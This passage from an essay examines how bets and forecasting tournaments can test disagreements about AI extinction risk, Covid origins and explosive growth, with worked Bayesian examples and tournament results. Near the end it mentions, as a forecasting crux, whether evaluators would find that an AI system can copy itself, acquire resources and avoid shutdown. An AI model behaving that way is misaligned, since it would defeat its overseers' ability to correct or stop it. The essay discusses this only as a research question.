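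They then divided the 30 releases by whether forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved their median date for general AI earlier or later. Nearly all of the fall in yields came around the 17 releases when the date moved earlier, with no clear change around the 13 when it moved later. The result for all 30 was statistically significant over 15 trading days on either side of a release, but not over 30 days after correcting for the number of tests. Thirty releases is also a small sample, and inflation and central banks were moving bond markets a great deal during this period.

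In the standard model with a γ of 2, the average release lowered investors' expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. It would be odd if better AI made investors expect slower growth. Andrews and Farboodi mention other possible explanations, such as that gains from AI would go to rich households that save most of them, or that AI would improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. They can't tell from their data which of these explanations is right.

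Bond prices also could not distinguish catastrophe from explosive growth, which Andrews and Farboodi (2025) call "doom" and "bliss" in an earlier version of *Pricing Transformative AI*. Money is worthless to the dead and almost worthless to people who can have anything they want, so a rise in the chance of either outcome has the same effect on yields. A government that saw real rates climb to 10% would know that investors expected an enormous change, but not whether they expected it to be good or bad.

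### What the result of a bet would prove

Caplan will probably have won his bets with Yudkowsky and Colbourn by January 2030. That would be almost no evidence that a 10% chance of doom by that date was too high, although many people will say it shows the pessimists were wrong. Someone who gave doom a 10% chance thought survival was 90% likely, and someone who gave it 0.1% thought survival was 99.9% likely, so survival favours the lower estimate by a ratio of only 1.1 to one. Survival would count heavily against an estimate of 95%.

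We could learn more from the growth bet, at least if the side betting on fast growth wins. If that side gave fast growth a 40% chance and its opponents gave it 2%, a boom by 2034 would favour the first estimate by 20 to one, whereas ordinary growth would favour the second by about 1.6 to one. A long series of bets on nearer events would test anyone's judgement better than either result.

Until a bet is settled, readers have to judge the arguments on each side, because willingness to bet doesn't show how good someone's reasons are. Barnett and Caplan were both willing to put money on their views about economic growth. Barnett expects fast growth because people could copy AI workers far more quickly than they raise children. Caplan answers that resources, politics and building permits would hold the economy back.

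A refusal to bet is weak evidence too. The economist Tyler Cowen fears that expecting scholars to bet on their views would tax ideas. In *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, on the blog Bet On It, Caplan replies that the norm mostly taxes people who think out loud and then won't back down when listeners criticise them. But a scholar who believes in a 10% chance of extinction can think the danger deserves urgent action and still have a good reason to refuse Caplan's usual terms, since she would probably have to repay twice what she received.

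The odds also don't measure how bad the outcome would be. Some bets don't even distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet on dramatic change in either direction. Two people who both put the probability of extinction at 10% could accept the same odds even if one wants to launch the technology to extend lives and the other wants to wait for the sake of people not yet born.

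## Why are such bets hard to settle, and what can replace them?

The astronomer Martin Rees has warned since 2002 that biotechnology could cause a catastrophe. On Long Bets, a website for public wagers whose winnings go to charity, he predicted that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. By bioerror he meant an accident as harmful as a terrorist attack. In 2017 the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker bet against him, with a $400 stake.

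Rees argued that thousands of people would soon be able to make dangerous germs, and that governments could enforce rules against this worldwide no better than they enforce drug laws. Pinker answered that few people want senseless destruction, and fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a superbug. He added that predictions of doom have a poor record. That record is weak evidence about predictions of human extinction, because nobody would have survived to record a correct one.

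### A cause that nobody could establish

Covid-19 easily passed the threshold. The science writer Matt Ridley counts at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. But the bet excluded natural pandemics, so the winner depended on whether the virus came from an animal or from a laboratory in Wuhan. The terms specified whose casualty figures to use, but not who would decide the cause.

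When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner. He and Rees immediately agreed to wait for clearer evidence and admitted that they might never be able to settle the bet, according to their joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021).

Pinker (2024) explains in *Betting men* that he and Rees had written no rigorous rules because they had not expected events to be so ambiguous. In 2022 they changed the question, adopting the settlement criterion from one that a user called Tamay had posted on Metaculus. Rees would win if at least two of 11 listed public health agencies stated by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Metaculus closed the question as "No" on 2 January 2025, so Pinker won under the agreed rule. It is unclear whether Long Bets has formally recorded the result.

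Shortly before the deadline, Pinker told Ridley that he expected to win the bet, though he put the chance of a lab leak at 0.6. Rees also thought a lab leak was more likely than not, so he lost the bet even though both men thought he had probably been right.

The agencies had little reason to speak. Public Health England no longer existed, and nobody expected China's agency to blame a Chinese laboratory. Ridley, who favours the lab-leak theory, attributes most of the other agencies' silence to bureaucratic inertia. He argues that they weren't going to take a position either way, so Rees would have won under a rule that required two of them to declare for a natural origin. Fortune (2025) reported that the CIA released an assessment less than four weeks after the deadline, concluding with "low confidence" that a laboratory origin was more likely. The CIA isn't a health agency, so an earlier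 release wouldn't have helped Rees.

Waiting longer might not have helped either, because people who study the evidence still disagree widely. According to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, 23 members of a World Health Organization advisory group reported in June 2025 that most peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), more than 50 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, gave a natural origin a 74% chance. But Levin (2025), in *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19*, calculates odds of 14,900 to one in favour of a lab leak, and Weissman (2026), in *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses*, also finds the odds strongly favour a research-related origin.

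Levin gets his figure by multiplying four ratios (2.3, 20, 27 and 12), which compounds any errors in them. If each ratio were three times too high, the odds would fall to about 184 to one. For the odds to fall to the superforecasters' view, each ratio would have to be about 14 times too high. Errors that large are possible if all four ratios depend on the same doubtful assumptions about the early outbreak.

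Forecasting sites have had the same trouble as Rees and Pinker. Metaculus' *Will it turn out that Covid-19 originated inside a research lab* attracted 877 forecasters and closed as "Ambiguous". Metaculus' *Will any body of the US federal government conclude that COVID-19 originated* (2021) also closed as "Ambiguous", though it should have been easier to settle because it was about announcements.

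Bettors can also name judges in advance. In *Practically-A-Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a standing offer by Saar Wilf, whose group Rootclaim estimates the probabilities of disputed claims. Wilf will bet $100,000 on Rootclaim's conclusions. If the truth may never come out, he will debate them before judges whom both sides accept. In 2024 Peter Miller won such a debate by persuading both judges that Covid had a natural origin. The verdict decided who got the money, but it depended on two people's opinions of the arguments they heard. Agreeing on judges can also be difficult, and Wilf and the vaccine critic Steve Kirsch spent a year stuck on that step.

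Another solution is to bet on what particular institutions will announce. The sceptic Michael Shermer has bet $1,000 that NASA, the National Science Foundation and the American Astronomical Society won't confirm extraterrestrial intelligence by the end of 2030, according to International Business Times UK's *Sceptic Michael Shermer Reportedly Bets That 'Extraterrestrials Will Not Be Confirmed'* (2026). His bet should be much easier to settle than the original wager between Rees and Pinker. But Shermer could win even if aliens exist, just as Pinker could win even if the virus leaked from a laboratory.

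### When a bettor is also the judge

Caplan and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, have a bet that runs until the end of 2044. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half that level. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. The odds imply a probability of 1,000/6,000, or about 17%, that such a year will occur. Output would have to grow by about 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years.

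Caplan decides who has won. Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it plausible that output really passed either limit, even if official figures don't show it. They chose this rule because AI might produce things that statisticians ignore. For example, Caplan has promised to count the output if AI systems are building huge amounts of equipment in space that no human buys or uses.

Nobody could write a rule for every strange possibility, so some discretion makes sense. But Caplan would have to put a value on machinery that benefits no human, with his own money at stake. A generous judge might say output had risen fivefold, and a strict one threefold. Karnofsky is relying on Caplan's reputation for honest betting, which is probably worth more to Caplan than $5,000.

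If either man dies or becomes incapacitated before the result is clear, nobody has to pay, though a backup judge chosen by Caplan will still declare a winner. This makes the bet less useful as a wager on catastrophe. If a disaster killed half of humanity at random, Karnofsky would be right, but he would probably get nothing, because there would be only a 25% chance that both men survived.

### Statistics that can change

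The people who made the 2026 growth bet tried to leave as little as possible to judgement. The terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* compare the US government's figure for output per person each quarter with the highest quarterly figure from at least a year earlier. If output per person fell from 100 to 80 in a recession and returned to 100 a year later, it would have grown 25% in a year but would not have passed its previous peak, so the bet would stay open.

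For the bet, only human beings count as people. If output doubled and the government began counting AI systems as people, one for every human, official output per person would stay the same. The bettors would leave out the AI systems and find that output per person had doubled.

Statisticians also revise their figures. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors will wait for the government's third estimate of that quarter. The first release to show growth above that range settles the bet, so a first estimate of 15.6% would be decisive even if the government later cut it to 14%.

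If the bettors disagree, or the government stops publishing the figures, a neutral arbiter will decide. But they haven't chosen one, and it will be harder to agree on one once each side knows which ruling would favour it. Official figures may also miss much of what AI does, such as improving services that people use for free. Karnofsky and Caplan dealt with this by trusting one man's judgement. The growth bettors accepted a measure that could be wrong because it is harder to argue about.

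Even narrow bets about AI can be hard to settle. *A list of all my bets* records a blogger's $100 bet, made in 2017, that no program would beat professional players of the video game StarCraft in 2018. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two of them, but perhaps only because it could enter commands faster than a human. Both bettors had assumed a fair contest without defining one, and the list gives the result as "Unclear".

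The choice of end date can matter as much as the definitions. The biologist Paul Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered to bet the economist Julian Simon that a series of environmental and social trends would get worse over ten years. *Truth Serum* reports that researchers later worked out who would have won. Some of the trends, such as the amount of fertile cropland per person, had no standard measure. When the researchers extended the comparison to more recent data, the result shifted in Simon's favour.

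### Getting paid

A long bet also depends on someone remembering it and the loser paying. In Econlib (2024), an economist describes how a man contacted him to pay a bet that the economist had forgotten. The economist thanked him for his integrity and remarked on how many people renege, then noticed a clause under which the man owed him nothing. The growth bettors haven't set any money aside, so if Andrew Ho refused to pay, he would lose only his reputation, even with $200,000 at stake.

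jefftk, in *Long Term Bets*, recommends simple trust between people who know each other, with an email to confirm the terms. If the sum is larger or trust is weaker, both can pay into a shared investment account, although one of them might still take the money and disappear.

Long Bets solves this problem by collecting the stakes at the start. Under the Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets*, each side pays at least $200. If both bettors are alive and agree on who won, the bet is settled. Otherwise, the foundation decides. But all bets must be at even odds, which makes the site a poor place to bet on unlikely disasters. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance would expect to lose money by betting on it at even odds, even if she could collect.

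Tying up money for years is also expensive. Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, assumes that the stakes earn 3% a year on Long Bets but could earn 7% in shares. If a bettor has a probability p of winning a bet that lasts t years, the bet does more for charity than shares would only if

2 × p × 1.03^t > 1.07^t.

| Length of the bet | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 54% |
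| 5 years | 60% |
| 10 years | 73% |
| 15 years | 89% |
| 18 years | 99% |

After a little more than 18 years, even a bettor certain to win would do better to invest the money and give it away later. A bet on the state of the world in 2100 would therefore be a bad investment for both sides under these rules.

Bettors may also die before a bet is settled. The physicist Freeman Dyson had bet $2,000 on where people would first find alien life, and Superinteressante's *Aposta sobre Nobel de Física feita há 18 anos se resolve* (2020) notes that he died without knowing whether he had won. Gwern lists a 2008 Long Bets prediction that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth within ten years. Its author could lose a bet on it but never collect, because nobody would be left to pay. A prepaid bet gets the money to the pessimist in time, though it reveals less about her beliefs than the stakes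 suggest.

### How little survival proves

Suppose one forecaster gives doom by 2030 a 50% chance, another gives it 1%, and we find them equally credible. The first thought survival was 50% likely and the second thought it was 99% likely. If humanity survives, Bayes' rule tells us to give the first forecaster a weight of

(0.5 × 0.5)/(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 34%.

The balance between them moves only from 50:50 to about 34:66. The table shows how the result changes with the first forecaster's estimate when the second's is fixed at 1%.

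| First forecaster's chance of doom | Weight on the first forecaster after survival |
|---|---|
| 10% | 48% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

The 10% and 1% forecasts stay almost level, although a government might respond to them very differently.

Survival is even weaker evidence about what happens later. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction by 2100, including a 2% chance by 2030. If humanity reaches 2030, her estimate for 2100 should fall only to 48/98, or about 49%. An opponent could win a bet against her in 2030 without giving her much reason to change her mind. If the danger comes from AI far more capable than any that exists, the years before anyone builds it could show that she was wrong about when it would arrive, but they would hardly test her view of what it would do.

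Bets on smaller disasters have the same weakness. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey put the chance of a smaller AI disaster by the end of 2050 at 62%. If that risk were spread evenly, it would be about 4% a year, or 11% over the first three years, so three years without such a disaster would not surprise that expert.

### Betting on earlier signs

Some people therefore want to bet on what AI does in the next few years. In February 2026, deBoer's *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* proposed a three-year bet. He says he will take extreme claims about AI seriously only when someone can show him the effects now. That standard is reasonable for claims about products already on sale, but it would be a bad way to decide whether to prevent an irreversible catastrophe, because the evidence would come too late.

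Forecasters can also look for smaller disasters that might come before an existential one. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) had seven forecasters estimate the chance that each of several dangers would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. On the questions that needed more subjective judgement, the group combined their answers using the geometric mean of the odds. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 50%, their odds are 1:99 and 1:1. The geometric mean is about 1:10, or 9%, whereas the simple average of the probabilities is 25.5%. The choice of method can therefore greatly change the group's answer when forecasters disagree as widely as they do about extinction.

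Whether an early sign would settle anything depends on what people think it implies. Suppose Alice thinks AI has a 20% chance of causing extinction and Bob thinks 0.1%. The table shows how each might respond to two possible signs.

| Sign | Forecaster | Chance the sign appears | Estimate of extinction if it does | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a serious accident | Alice | 20% | 40% | 15% |
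| | Bob | 20% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| AI automates most AI research | Alice | 60% | 30% | 5% |
| | Bob | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |

The accident would make both of them more worried, but it wouldn't bring their estimates closer together. Since they consider it equally likely, they have no reason to bet on it, and the average gap between them afterwards would be the same as now, about 20 percentage points. They could bet instead on whether AI research will be automated. If it isn't, Alice's estimate would fall from 20% to 5%. If it is, Bob's would rise tenfold but remain far below hers.

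A good early sign must therefore be something one side expects more than the other does, and each side should write down beforehand how much it would change their view. Otherwise they could end up like Rees and Pinker, who saw a catastrophe far larger than the one they had bet on and still couldn't say what it proved.

### Predicting other people's predictions

When nobody can check the answer to a question, people can bet on how opinion about it will change. In 2024 Alexander bet supporters of the lab-leak theory that two more years of evidence would not persuade superforecasters of it. He reported in *Open Thread 446* in August 2026 that a new poll had favoured a natural origin at about the same rate as before, and that he had won $250,000. He admitted that he had been betting at least as much on people's reluctance to change their minds as on the origin of Covid.

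In 2021, forecasters answered two linked questions about the origin of COVID-19. The first, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *[Experimental] Did COVID-19 originate in a lab in Wuhan, China?*, was not scored because nobody expected a clear answer. In the second, the same people predicted what the crowd's answer to the first would be on 1 October, and were scored on accuracy. The organisers warned that people could cheat by answering the first question falsely to move the crowd towards their prediction on the second.

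Reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), makes that harder by using separate groups. Forecasters in one group predict another group's median answer to the same question, and the closest predictions earn the most. If each group expects the other to reason carefully, its best strategy is to look for the truth as well. When Karger and his co-authors tested the method on questions with known answers, it produced forecasts about as accurate as those from people rewarded for being right.

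That test can't show whether the method works for extinction. On ordinary questions, forecasters can learn from similar events, which moves both groups towards the truth. On extinction, both groups might share the same mistake and reward each other for it. The method also discourages dissent. Someone who privately believes the risk is 15%, but expects the other group's median to be 1%, gets the best score by answering 1%, so her answer won't reflect any evidence that only she has.

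### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, and most of the others were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. They made forecasts alone, discussed them within their own group, and then worked in teams that mixed the two groups. Finally, they read another team's arguments. The organisers offered money for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy.

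The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance of disaster by 2100. The last column shows specialists in the relevant field. The pathogen figures come from *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and the AI figures come from the institute's 2023 report on the tournament, *Forecasting Existential Risks*. A catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

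| Danger | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% |
| Catastrophe from engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Extinction from engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The groups came closest on natural pandemics, which have a long history. They were a hundredfold apart on extinction from engineered pathogens, which has no precedent. This suggests that they differed mainly in how to reason without past cases. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, so they start with a very low estimate for an event that has never happened.

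Both groups also put the expected number of laboratory pathogen escapes killing at least 1,000 people by 2050 below one. If Rees is right about Covid, an accident thousands of times deadlier than that threshold had already happened when they made the forecast.

Few participants changed their minds, despite months of discussion and the prizes for persuasion. They had little chance to do so on pathogens, because the organisers feared that a debate could spread dangerous ideas and collected those forecasts in separate surveys without explanations. But participants did debate AI, and the gap there stayed wide too.

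Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower chances of extinction. This might mean that people with good judgement are less worried, or that people with ordinary opinions find it easier to guess what others think.

The outcomes of some of the short-run forecasts are now known. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported reaching that level in July 2025.

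That result favours the experts' forecast by about 3.7 to one. Survival until 2030 would favour a 1% forecast of doom over a 50% forecast by only two to one. A mathematics contest can therefore separate forecasters better, but it tests their views on AI progress, not on whether capable AI will kill people. The institute found no clear link between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about long-run risk, so we can't tell from the results so far which group to trust about 2100.

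### Finding out why people disagree

Forecasters who don't agree can still work out what divides them. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading and discussion. The participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Group | Median before | Median after |
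|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the worried group lowered its estimates. Its median estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved before 2030 and bring their views closer together. The best one they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Many sceptics thought that people would notice such abilities and respond in time, so finding them would not by itself make a catastrophe seem likely.

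The groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction or a severe fall in human wellbeing, compared with 40% in the worried group. So much of their disagreement about this century was about how quickly AI would become powerful and how well people would adapt. They could settle bets about the speed of AI progress within a few years if they chose specific tasks and dates. It is harder to test how well people will adapt, because a society that copes well with today's AI might still fail to cope with a much more capable system.
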